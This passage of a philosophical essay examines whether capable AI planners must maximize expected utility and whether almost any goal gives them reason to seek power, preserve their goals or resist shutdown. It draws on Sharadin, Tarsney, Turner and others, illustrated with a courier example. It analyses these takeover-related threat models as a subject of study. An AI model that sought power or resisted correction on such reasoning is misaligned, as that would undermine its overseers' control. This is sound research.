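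The planning premise includes none of these axioms. It does not require a planner to be able to compare every pair of plans, which may be impossible if the planner's goals share no common scale. It also does not rule out cyclic preferences or place any conditions on choices between gambles.

We could strengthen the premise by supposing that the planner gives every plan a single score and always picks the plan with the highest. This guarantees completeness and transitivity, because any two scores can be compared and their order never cycles. It doesn't guarantee continuity or independence, which concern how a lottery's score relates to the scores of its parts. In Castagnoli and Li Calzi's account, completeness, transitivity and continuity are enough to give each lottery a score, but independence is also needed to make that score a probability-weighted average over outcomes.

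The system that prefers to toss a coin between two towns has such a score but violates independence. The courier who will not accept any risk of losing the parcel in exchange for an earlier delivery violates continuity. She prefers a certain evening delivery to any gamble between a noon delivery and no delivery, however good the odds. She prefers noon only when it is certain, so there are no odds at which the two options are equally good.

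The critic may answer that a capable planner would satisfy the axioms anyway, because violating them is self-defeating. This generalizes Omohundro's exploitation argument. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* treats the rule against circular preferences as one instance of a large family of theorems that lead to the same core principles.

According to *There are no coherence theorems*, no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse for it than another available strategy. This seems right about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which connects the four axioms to a utility function but does not show that violating them leaves an agent worse off. Showing that each violation does so requires a separate argument.

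*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes a more modest case for the axioms, warning that if an agent violates continuity or independence, its choices may change in unintuitive ways as the probabilities in its model change. This gives a designer a reason to want the axioms to hold, but it isn't evidence that a trained planner satisfies them.

### A utility function without expected utility

Even an agent with cardinal utilities and precise probabilities need not maximize expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, goods that cannot be measured against each other, and imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a well-known alternative in response to the problem of risk aversion.

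Buchak's theory adds a risk function, *r*, which represents how much weight an agent gives to a chance of doing better. It takes a probability and returns a number between 0 and 1, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. To get an agent's risk-weighted utility, we take the formula that builds up expected utility in steps and replace each chance of reaching a step with *r* of that chance:

REU = U(*o*₁) + Σ [U(*o*ₖ) − U(*o*ₖ₋₁)] × *r*(P(*o*ₖ or better)).

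Suppose an agent gives weight *r*(*p*) to a gain it has probability *p* of getting. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², it gives uncertain gains less weight than expected utility would.

Suppose the courier has this second risk function and the original utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. The motorway's 70 percent chance now counts as only 0.7² = 0.49, and the back roads still score 0.6 because an evening delivery is certain. She takes the back roads, although the motorway has the higher expected utility.

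An ordinary maximizer would make the same choice if it valued an evening delivery at 0.8, so we need a second choice to distinguish the two. Suppose a coin toss will decide who delivers the parcel. If it lands heads, a colleague with a faster van will deliver it by noon. If it lands tails, the courier will drive, and she has to name her route before the toss. If she names the back roads, the parcel has a 50 percent chance of arriving by noon and otherwise arrives by evening, so the risk-weighted utility is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.70. If she names the motorway, the chance of a noon delivery is 50 + 35 = 85 percent, and otherwise the parcel never arrives. The risk-weighted utility is then 0.85², or about 0.72, so she now names the motorway.

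No ordinary utility function fits both choices. If delivery by noon has a utility of 1 and no delivery has a utility of 0, an expected utility maximizer takes the back roads in the first case only if evening delivery has a utility of at least 0.7, and names the motorway in the second only if evening delivery has a utility of at most 0.7. At exactly 0.7, the maximizer would be indifferent in both cases, but she has a strict preference in each.

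The two choices also make it harder for her to carry out her plan. If the coin lands tails, she is back in the original situation and would rather take the back roads than the motorway she named. To follow through, she must either be unable to change her route or be disposed to stick to a plan she no longer prefers. One of Carlsmith's 2025 conditions is that later behavior not undermine the plan, and a planner like the courier could fail to meet it without making any mistake about her goals or the odds.

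Her risk function matters less when a ranking of outcomes is enough to predict her choice. Because *r* rises with *p*, she never chooses a lottery over one that dominates it, and if she cared only about whether the parcel arrived, she would pick the route most likely to deliver it. But when an opportunity brings both a gain and a risk, someone who knew her exact utilities could still predict the wrong choice by assuming that she maximizes expected utility.

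### One criterion for one task, or for every task

It took two choices to show that the risk-weighted courier was not maximizing expected utility. The critic faces this difficulty in general: when a planner picks its best plan for a single task, some utility function will usually fit that choice, because one choice puts so few limits on the utilities. The claim that the planner maximizes expected utility becomes informative only when the same function also has to fit its other choices.

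Tarsney makes the more demanding assumption. His agent has the same utility function in every decision tree it could face, and always ranks its possible next steps by the utility that function assigns to the futures they open up. The ranking doesn't depend on which other options are available or what the agent chose earlier.

Carlsmith allows objectives to vary with circumstances. Suppose the dispatcher asks the courier for speed on Monday and low fuel use on Tuesday. The courier takes the motorway on Monday and the back roads on Tuesday, though the odds and fuel costs are the same on both days. Each day she picks the plan that rates highest by that day's objective, but no single function of delivery times and fuel makes the motorway strictly better on Monday and the back roads strictly better on Tuesday. An AI system that takes its goal from each new request may behave the same way.

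The argument for power-seeking requires a system to keep the same criterion from when it starts to gain power until it uses that power. Suppose the courier could spend Monday clearing a private road that would make her faster for the rest of the month. She has a reason to do this only if the criterion she uses on Monday covers the later deliveries, and the road will serve that purpose only if she still cares about those deliveries when it is ready. But the same criterion need not govern the system's choices in every other task. A system could seek power for one objective during one long project and for another during the next, without any single utility function covering both.

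The exploitation argument is more demanding than an argument from planning because it concerns consistency between separate choices. Nobody could detect Omohundro's cycle of preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago from one decision. An argument from planning has to address such inconsistencies only if they interrupt the plan.

Some versions of the worry do require objectives that carry over between tasks. If a system gained power in small steps over hundreds of short tasks, and no step helped with the task at hand, the system would have to be pursuing the same goal in all of them. But even this requires only a stable goal, not a measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

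### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, the system receives a number called a reward at each step. The standard goal is to maximize the expected total, usually with less weight on later rewards. Tarsney notes that existing power-seeking theorems typically assume an agent that maximizes this total, or one that developers have trained to maximize it. He regards this as a fairly specific assumption about the agent's final goals.

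It is also stronger than the four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that the four axioms are enough for a utility function over whole histories, but that expressing the same preferences through rewards that depend only on the agent's most immediate experience requires an additional axiom. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that without an additivity axiom, step-by-step rewards may need a second signal that multiplies them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that representing a goal by a reward already excludes goals whose parts can't be compared.

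An example from Mertens and colleagues shows how an ordinary objective can fail to fit this form. An employer assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to different amounts of a toxic substance. A large dose in one day can cause one kind of harm immediately, a moderate total over a month can cause another, and a low average over several months or years can cause a third. None of these harms rises in proportion to the dose. A reward for each day captures only the first harm, and in their numerical example, planning for the different timescales leads to different schedules. The employer has a clear objective, to protect the workers from all three harms, but the standard methods apply the utility function at one timescale at a time.

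### Utility functions that fit any behavior

The critic can still reply that each of these planners maximizes some utility function, because Shah's construction provides one for any behavior. The function assigns 1 to the action the agent's policy would take after a given history and 0 to any other. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* describes nearly the same construction, with a reward of +1 for the action the policy specifies and −1 for any other.

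This does not conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which constrains an agent only when the same outcomes turn up in different choices. Here, the outcomes are whole histories, including the agent's actions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the lotteries resulting from two different actions then have no outcomes in common, so we can never check whether the agent treats an outcome consistently. Shah adds that most of the axioms concern probabilities, so if the world is deterministic, they require only that the agent's preferences between outcomes be transitive. We can always satisfy this requirement by ranking whichever history the agent chose above the ones it rejected.

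Splitting outcomes in this way would also let us describe the risk-weighted courier as maximizing expected utility. We could say that an evening delivery is worth 0.8 to her if she knows, when she picks her route, that the parcel will arrive then, and 0.6 if she doesn't. That may be true, since people value certainty. But the explanation is useful only if we also use it to predict what she will do in other cases where she could know the delivery time in advance. If we introduce a new kind of outcome each time she surprises us, we end up with Shah's function.

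A utility function fixed in advance is much more useful. Suppose an observer describes outcomes only by delivery time and sees the courier turn down the motorway when it has a 70 percent chance of a noon delivery but take it at 85 percent. If she maximizes expected utility, an evening delivery is worth between 0.7 and 0.85 to her. The observer can then predict that she will turn down the motorway at 60 percent and take it at 90 percent, and would be wrong if she didn't. Nobody can use Shah's function to make such a prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing what she will do.

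A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that his argument is technically sound and builds on this difference in predictive value. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) draws a similar contrast. It shows that one can represent any deterministic behavior as the uniquely optimal solution to some control problem. The classical theorems constrain the representation much more, determining it up to fairly simple transformations.

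Shah's function also doesn't support an argument for power-seeking. Suppose someone is about to unplug the spinning robot, and its policy is to go on spinning. The function gives it 1 for spinning and 0 for protecting the plug, so it has no reason to protect itself. To conclude that a system would resist, we need a function that rates the outcomes of its actions, and we need grounds for that function before we see what the system does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly concludes that coherence in general is uninformative without further assumptions, such as limits on the possible utility functions.

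For trained AI systems, those grounds are still incomplete. *Math for AI safety* suggests that competition may select for agents that are well modeled as maximizing an objective, and that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly in its reward. But it also says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, a critic who attributes a utility function to a trained planner has to infer it from some of the planner's choices and test it on others, like the observer with the courier.

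## What it means to promote an objective

Carlsmith predicts that a planner will seek power where doing so would promote its objectives. An action promotes a goal when it furthers that goal, and this relation seems to need much less structure than a utility function. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, and we can know this without knowing how much worse it is to be soaked than damp. But promotion is hard to define exactly. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that on the available definitions, it is false that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources on a dangerous scale.

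### Sharadin's version of the argument

Sharadin finds this argument in Bostrom's work:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever goals a superintelligent agent has, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

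The same argument can be made about power or influence. A reason here is only something that counts in favor of an action, so other reasons may outweigh it. Sharadin sets aside the question of how strong it is.

He accepts premise 1, as most philosophers do, but Joseph Raz argues in *Instrumental Rationality* that having a goal does not by itself provide a reason. This dispute matters little for predicting behavior, since a planner that acts on its objectives will do so whether or not they give it good reasons.

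Premise 2 rests on a strong intuition. Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent would have a reason to press the button, whatever it wanted. Resources seem to work similarly. An agent can use energy directly, or sell it and buy what it needs, so more energy looks better for almost any goal. Sharadin finds this intuitive, but because the conclusion might persuade people not to build such systems at all, he thinks we should not accept it on intuition alone. We first need to know what "promotes" means.

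### More likely than what?

On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Bostrom seems to have had this in mind when he described convergent means as those that raise an agent's chance of success. But this account needs a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin tests three using the example of a job applicant called Artie.

One answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. This implies that doing nothing can never promote a goal, but sometimes it is the only way to promote one. For example, suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, and the department will hire him unless he contacts it, even to follow up.

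Another answer is that an action promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved with the action than without it. Suppose Artie will get a job if he emails the head of the department or the dean, but not if he emails the president of the college, and that he will email the dean if he doesn't email the head of the department. His chance of getting the job is then 100 percent whether or not he emails the head of the department, so this account implies that emailing her does not promote his goal, even though it guarantees that he gets the job. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015) similarly argue in *Reason to Promotion Inferences* that an action can promote a desire that is already certain to be satisfied, even though nothing can raise that probability further.

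The last answer compares the goal's probability just after the action with its probability just before. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He may publish regularly, sporadically or never:

| Publishing | Chance that Artie does this | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Sporadically | 10% | 75% |
| Never | 2% | 0.1% |

Before Artie decides, his chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91 percent. If he starts to publish sporadically, it falls to 75 percent, so on this account sporadic publishing works against his goal. That seems wrong, since publishing sporadically gives him a far better chance than not publishing. It counts as working against his goal only because he is conscientious and was likely to do something better.

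### One act rather than another

The repair that Sharadin favors is to name the alternative. Doing A *rather than B* promotes a goal G if and only if

P(G given A) > P(G given B).

Whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative. Artie's sporadic publishing promotes his getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Writing to the head of department promotes getting the job compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. When we say simply that an action promotes a goal, the context supplies the alternative.

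Ordinary reasons often depend on which alternatives are being compared. *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion* (Snedegar 2013) borrows the example of a friend's birthday, which is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake.

The claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until we specify the alternative, and Sharadin considers two. If the alternative is acquiring no resources at all, the claim is very plausible, but the reason it gives an agent to acquire extreme resources is dangerous only if those are the agent's only two options. Sharadin compares it to the claim that almost any goal a man called Brett might have gives him a reason to cook and eat people. This is true if the alternative is cooking and eating poison, but it's no cause for alarm, because Brett can eat something else. Sharadin adds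 that if the worry concerned only the choice between extreme resources and none, we could remove it by guaranteeing every agent a basic income.

If the alternative is acquiring moderate resources, a reason to acquire extreme resources would be dangerous in many situations, since moderate acquisition may be compatible with human safety and extreme acquisition may not. But Sharadin thinks the premise is false for many goals under this contrast. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with extreme wealth. The premise is plausible under the other contrast, but the conclusion is then harmless.

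The gum example is weaker than it looks. Two different plans rarely have exactly the same chance of success, and an agent with no deadline could use extra resources to guard against very small risks, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does when it keeps rechecking its count. An agent that simply maximizes its chance of success would prefer a plan that improves that chance even slightly. But pursuing extreme resources brings its own risks, so for easy goals the modest plan may well have the slightly better chance.

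### How well the world fits a goal

Sharadin then considers an account that starts from fit rather than probability. In 2015, Sharadin had proposed that an action can also promote a goal by making the world fit it better. Suppose Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach. A world in which she has counted 99 percent of the grains fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half, so each grain she counts promotes it. Formally, the account needs only a ranking of possible worlds by how well they fit the goal. An action promotes the goal if the world in which the agent performs the action ranks above the actual world as it was beforehand.

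This account can handle goals that nobody can achieve, whose probability therefore stays at zero. An example is the desire to have no desires. Buddhist training that reduced a person's desires from 511 to 499 would bring the world closer to fitting that desire.

DiPaolo and Behrends doubt that the training promotes this desire. A person who wants to have no desires probably also wants to have fewer, and that second desire is enough to explain why the training appeals to her. If she had only the first, it is not obvious that she would have any reason to undergo it. The same doubt applies to the courier. If all she wants is for the parcel to arrive, she has no preference between leaving it one mile from the door and leaving it fifty miles away.

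Sharadin's own objection is that fit gives almost no support to convergence. A person with a million dollars who wants a stick of gum does not bring the world closer to that goal by gaining one more dollar. In general, more resources don't make the world match a goal better unless the goal calls for them. An agent with such a goal may be dangerous, but Bostrom's argument was supposed to apply to almost any goal.

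If we take fit this strictly, however, the objection also rules out actions that clearly promote a goal. Filling the van with petrol promotes delivery by making it more likely, even though it does not make the world look any more like one in which the parcel has arrived. Defenders of the fit account accept this, and usually add that raising the probability of success is also a way of promoting a goal. Sharadin replies that we must then ask again what to compare the action with, which brings back the contrastive repair.

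One way to combine the two ideas comes close to restoring a utility function. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, compare actions by the weighted sum of how well the world would fit a desire in each possible outcome. With *F*(*o*) for the fit of outcome *o*, the expected fit of an action *a* is

Σ P(*o* given *a*) × *F*(*o*),

which has the same form as expected utility, except that it applies to one desire at a time. It also needs the same extra information. If the courier wants to deliver all ten of her parcels, a ranking of outcomes cannot tell us whether delivering six counts as a fit of 0.6 or 0.4, and this decides whether six for certain beats an even chance of ten or none.

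The account of promotion that uses the least structure only ranks outcomes by how well they fit the objective, and it can't explain why ordinary means are useful. An account based on the probability of success can explain this, but it treats each goal as either achieved or not. An account based on expected fit allows for partial success, but it requires a numerical scale for fit.

### Comparing plans instead

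A defender of the power-seeking argument can answer that planners don't need a theory of promotion, because they compare plans anyway. To predict that a planner will seek power, we need only show that some power-gaining plan rates higher by its objectives than the alternatives. The contrastive account then describes what a planner already does. Brett doesn't worry us, because he has better options for dinner. Whether an AI system would have better options than gaining power depends on the system and its situation.

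This reply seems right, so Sharadin's argument does not show that planners won't seek power. But the reply also considerably weakens the original claim, which covered almost any goal, because the comparison has to be made goal by goal. Ngo and colleagues, who defend the worry, accept part of this, since a system that wants to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched it. They focus on systems with broad final goals, which they expect to have instrumental goals on a much larger scale.

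Sharadin considers a similar argument about open-ended goals, which are Bostrom's favorite examples. An agent with such a goal, like calculating the digits of pi, can always use more resources. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also points out that *having* extreme resources may help an agent even when *pursuing* them does not, because getting them is harder than getting moderate resources and can fail in more damaging ways.

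Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of reaching its goal with moderate resources and a 99 percent chance with extreme ones. Suppose also that an attempt to gain extreme resources fails one time in five, and that failure leaves the agent unable to reach its goal. The attempt then gives it a chance of 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 percent, so it should settle for moderate resources. Now suppose its goal is so ambitious that it has only a 10 percent chance with moderate resources and a 60 percent chance with extreme ones. The same attempt gives it a 48 percent chance, which is much better than settling for moderate resources. Whether the agent should seek power therefore depends on its goal, its odds of gaining power and what it can do without it.

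The reply also assumes that we can tell which plan gains power. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring.

A further concession is that an agent with several goals may not do what promotes one of them. Under Premise 1 of Sharadin's version, an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes *one* of its goals, but a planner has to choose in light of all of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, so we can't infer what the agent will do without knowing its other goals and how much weight each one has. A private road that made the courier faster would promote one of her goals, but she might still turn it down if it used too much fuel.

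None of these concessions requires a utility function over all outcomes. For a goal that an agent either achieves or does not, the comparison requires only probabilities of success. But the claim about "almost any goal" was meant to let us do without the information about goals and alternatives that this comparison requires.

### Taking the means, or achieving as much as possible

The reply also assumes that a rational agent will choose the plan that best serves its goals. Philosophers often use a less demanding idea of instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as adopting suitable means to one's ends. The usual requirement is that if you have an end and believe you must do something to achieve it, you should intend to do it. Decision theorists typically make the stronger demand that an agent choose the option it expects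 to bring about the most of what it values.

A norm about necessary means will rarely require an agent to seek power, because power is rarely strictly necessary for anything. A courier who must deliver by noon, and has a road that will get her there in time, does not violate the norm by failing to look for a faster one. Sergio Tenenbaum's theory, which Brunero discusses in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, extends the norm to means an agent could do without. But Tenenbaum does not require agents to maximize. Andreou (2023) reports that he thinks a rational agent will often have to look for acceptable ways of realizing her ends instead.

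The norms also differ in how much they require an agent's goals to fit together. According to the philosopher Brian Kim, the traditional decision-theoretic view requires all of an agent's beliefs and desires to be coherent, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that people often construct their preferences for the decision at hand. Kim starts instead from a minimal notion of instrumental rationality, whose requirements apply only relative to a particular goal. An agent can meet such requirements without having a utility function.

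### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that an AI system would protect its goals from change, because it is less likely to achieve a goal if it stops pursuing it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that the less demanding norm does not support this claim. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are.

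Suppose that on Monday night the courier has the goal of delivering a parcel on Tuesday, and that she can simply give it up. She does, and on Tuesday the parcel stays in the van. She has failed to take the means to delivery, but delivery is no longer her goal, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. Southan and his coauthors call this the timing problem. They claim only that means-rationality doesn't forbid giving up a goal, and don't deny that keeping it usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

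The obvious reply is that she makes her mistake on Monday. She still wants the parcel to arrive and can see that it won't if she drops the goal, so keeping the goal is a necessary means to delivering it. Southan and his coauthors answer that means-rationality allows an agent to arrange to miss a goal if the agent will no longer have that goal when it misses it. This makes goals a special case among means. If she threw away the van keys on Monday night, they would agree that she was being irrational, because she would still want to deliver the parcel on Tuesday.

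Treating goals as special has some independent support. Many philosophers think an agent can meet the requirement to take necessary means in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. The entry adds that these don't all seem equally rational, but it singles out only giving up the belief as worse. On this view, an agent can legitimately resolve a conflict between ends and means by dropping the end.

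Tenenbaum's theory suggests a different reply. Andreou examines his idea that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. If that is possible, the courier may have failed at something that takes both days even if she made no mistake on either Monday or Tuesday. Anyone who gives this reply would have to explain what requirement applies to the whole period, and why it still applies to her after she has changed her mind.

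For predicting what AI systems will do, the better reply is that the timing problem does not arise for a planner of the kind Carlsmith describes. Such a planner chooses actions by rating their outcomes, and on Monday it rates them by the criteria it has on Monday. If those criteria rank delivery above non-delivery, and dropping the goal makes delivery less likely, then keeping the goal is the better plan. This argument requires only a ranking of two outcomes. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to reach a similar result, that instrumental rationality biases an agent's choices toward preserving its desires even if those desires are chosen at random.

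The result depends on what the planner's criteria cover. If the courier cares only about what she gets done on Monday, she loses nothing by dropping a goal for Tuesday. A planner that wanted its goals to be satisfied, *whatever they turned out to be*, might prefer to replace a difficult goal with an easy one.

In comments on the paper, Southan calls it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to preserve their goals, and says the paper disputes only the claim that instrumental rationality alone is reason to expect this. He adds that an argument from such preferences assumes more about the system than Omohundro and Bostrom might like, because they wanted a thesis that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know. The argument from planning already has that narrower scope, since Carlsmith applies it only to systems that choose actions for their outcomes.

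## Why having more options is useful, and to whom

A forecaster has to know an agent's goals to compare plans goal by goal. Defenders of instrumental convergence want a reason to expect power to help whatever the goals are, and Carlsmith offers one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. If the agent prefers some outcomes to others, then more options, other things equal, make it more likely that the agent can reach an outcome it prefers. He adds that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

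A courier needs no utility function to see why a new road could be useful. She can ignore it, so it shouldn't leave her worse off, and it may be better than the roads she has. But it is hard to say exactly when one position offers more options than another, and the researchers who have tried to do so have brought utility back in, at different points in their arguments.

### Power as an average over goals

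Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function *R*, which stands for a possible goal, gives each state a number. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For each *R*, let V*(*s*) be the largest total that the agent can expect to collect from state *s* onward. The power of *s* is then

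POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is an average over many reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. Inside the room it is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

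This definition uses utility twice. V* is the reward that a maximizer of expected reward would get, and the average adds together rewards from different goals. If we multiply every number in one *R* by 100, an agent with that goal makes the same choices, but the goal counts for a hundred times as much in the average. This measure of power therefore depends partly on how we scale the goals, which we can't learn from any agent's choices.

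Empowerment is also a measure of options, but it doesn't use utility. In a simple deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states an agent could reach in *n* steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of *n* is arbitrary and that the measure misses some kinds of control. They describe two environments with equal empowerment, even though the agent can pick the best intermediate state and the best later state independently in only one of them. They acknowledge that counting whole paths might fix this, so their objection doesn't show that power has to be defined through utility.

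Either kind of measure can overstate what an agent can do. Someone at a lottery counter has the option of buying the winning ticket, but we wouldn't say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore add a version of power based on the policies an agent knows about, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends their results to agents that don't act optimally.

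Even a perfect maximizer does not always do best by gaining power in this sense. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with power 2/3, yet northeast is optimal with probability 2/3. Power is an average over goals, so one state can have more power than another because it is much better for some goals, even if the other is slightly better for most.

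### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney defines power in terms of probabilities, without using utility. His agent faces a decision tree, made up of choices and chance events, that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy for the tree gives the agent a lottery over those outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney introduces a utility function when he asks what an agent would do with a chance to gain such power, because he assumes that it maximizes expected utility.

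Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, must not exclude any range of utility functions, and must give no probability to complete indifference, but is otherwise unrestricted. He then compares two positions in four ways and works out how likely the agent is to choose the more powerful one.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
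|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more | it is more likely than not to choose power |
| Interiority | every lottery that the other offers, with room to adjust each one in every direction | it chooses power with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | the same as inclusion, after relabeling the outcomes | it is at least as likely to choose power as not |
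| Permuted interiority | the same as interiority, after relabeling the outcomes | it is more likely than not to choose power |

Tarsney's results for inclusion and interiority are easy to prove, and Gallow warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful, but so is anything else you might use and can get for free, such as birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results still have implications for what an agent would give up to gain power, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it.

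He also argues that the two relations cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that is destroyed has only one lottery left, which is what happens in its absence. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival includes destruction. Inclusion also holds for free information, since an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power come close to interiority if they help with any goal the agent might adopt, though Tarsney admits that this requires considerable idealization.

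### What the proofs take from expected utility

In Tarsney's proof for inclusion, the agent can't do worse with the wider set because its best lottery in the narrower set is also in the wider one. A random agent also has some chance of strictly preferring the wider set, because for any lottery found only in that set, some utility functions rank it above everything in the narrower set.

The claim about the extra lottery depends on expected utility. Expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the lotteries that a maximizer rates equally lie on a flat surface. Because the agent can randomize, each set of lotteries contains every mixture of its members, and a flat surface can always separate such a set from a point outside it. This argument does not apply to an agent that does not weigh probabilities this way, such as the risk-weighted courier.

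The claim that having more options can't make an agent worse off requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose an agent has incomplete preferences, so that it neither ranks some pairs of lotteries nor considers them equally good, but it never picks a lottery when it prefers another available one. When it picks from a wider set, it prefers nothing else in that set to its choice, and this includes everything in the narrower set.

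It may not have gained anything, though. Suppose the courier has only her ranking of outcomes, and the back roads are her only route until the motorway opens. She then has an extra option, but neither route dominates the other, so her ranking gives her no reason to pay for it. An expected utility maximizer might not pay for it either, but it could always work out whether the option was worth the price.

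With interiority, the agent is sure to gain from having the wider set. Tarsney starts from the agent's best lottery in the narrower set and moves a little probability from an outcome with lower utility to one with higher utility. The new lottery has higher expected utility, and if the change is small enough, it is still in the wider set, because that set extends beyond the original lottery in every direction.

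This step uses the utility function only to determine which of two outcomes is better, not by how much. So the agent needs only to strictly prefer one outcome to another and to respect stochastic dominance, which means that if probability is moved from a worse outcome to a better one, the agent prefers the new lottery to the old one. The step works for every lottery in the narrower set, so the agent doesn't have to know which one is best.

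For example, suppose the courier has a single plan, with a 30 percent chance of a noon delivery, a 40 percent chance of an evening delivery and a 30 percent chance of none. We can write this lottery as (0.30, 0.40, 0.30). She can move to a position that also offers (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). The new lottery shifts five percentage points from evening to noon without changing the risk of failure, so it dominates the old one. If noon has utility 1 and evening has utility *u*, the gain is 0.05 × (1 − *u*). This is positive for any *u* below 1, so we can predict that she will move without knowing the exact value of *u*.

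That one extra lottery would not help a colleague who likes parcels to arrive in the evening. It also wouldn't clearly help one who prefers noon to no delivery but has no view on how an evening delivery compares with either. Interiority covers them as well, because the wider position then offers small changes in every direction. Suppose it contains all of these lotteries and every mixture of them:

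| Five points of probability move | Noon | Evening | No delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| from evening to noon | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| from no delivery to noon | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| from noon to evening | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| from no delivery to evening | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| from noon to no delivery | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| from evening to no delivery | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Anyone who strictly prefers one of the three outcomes to another will prefer some lottery in the table to the original plan. The same holds in general, because a lottery in the interior of a wider set gives every outcome some chance, so anyone with a strict preference can move some probability from a less preferred outcome to a more preferred one.

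The independence axiom implies respect for dominance, which is a much weaker condition. The risk-weighted courier violates independence but still respects dominance. The courier who won't accept any added risk of losing the parcel also respects dominance, although she violates continuity. Interiority therefore gives all of these agents a reason to prefer power whatever their goals, so the result does not depend on how likely different goals are.

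Dominance even explains why such an agent would accept a small risk to gain options. Suppose moving to the wider position carries a 5 percent risk that the parcel never arrives. If the move succeeds, the courier can choose (0.35, 0.40, 0.25). Overall, her chance of a noon delivery is 0.95 × 0.35, or about 33 percent, and her chance of no delivery is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or just under 29 percent. Both are better than under the old plan, so her ranking of the outcomes is enough reason to accept the risk.

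At a risk of 10 percent, the chance of no delivery rises to 32.5 percent, and neither lottery dominates the other. A maximizer who gives an evening delivery a utility of 0.6 would stay put, because the old plan has an expected utility of 0.54 and the move has 0.9 × 0.59, or about 0.53. One who gives it 0.2 would move, because the old plan has an expected utility of 0.38 and the move has 0.9 × 0.43, or about 0.39. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so we need their utilities to predict their choices. For this wider position, the ranking alone justifies the move only up to a risk of about 6.7 percent.

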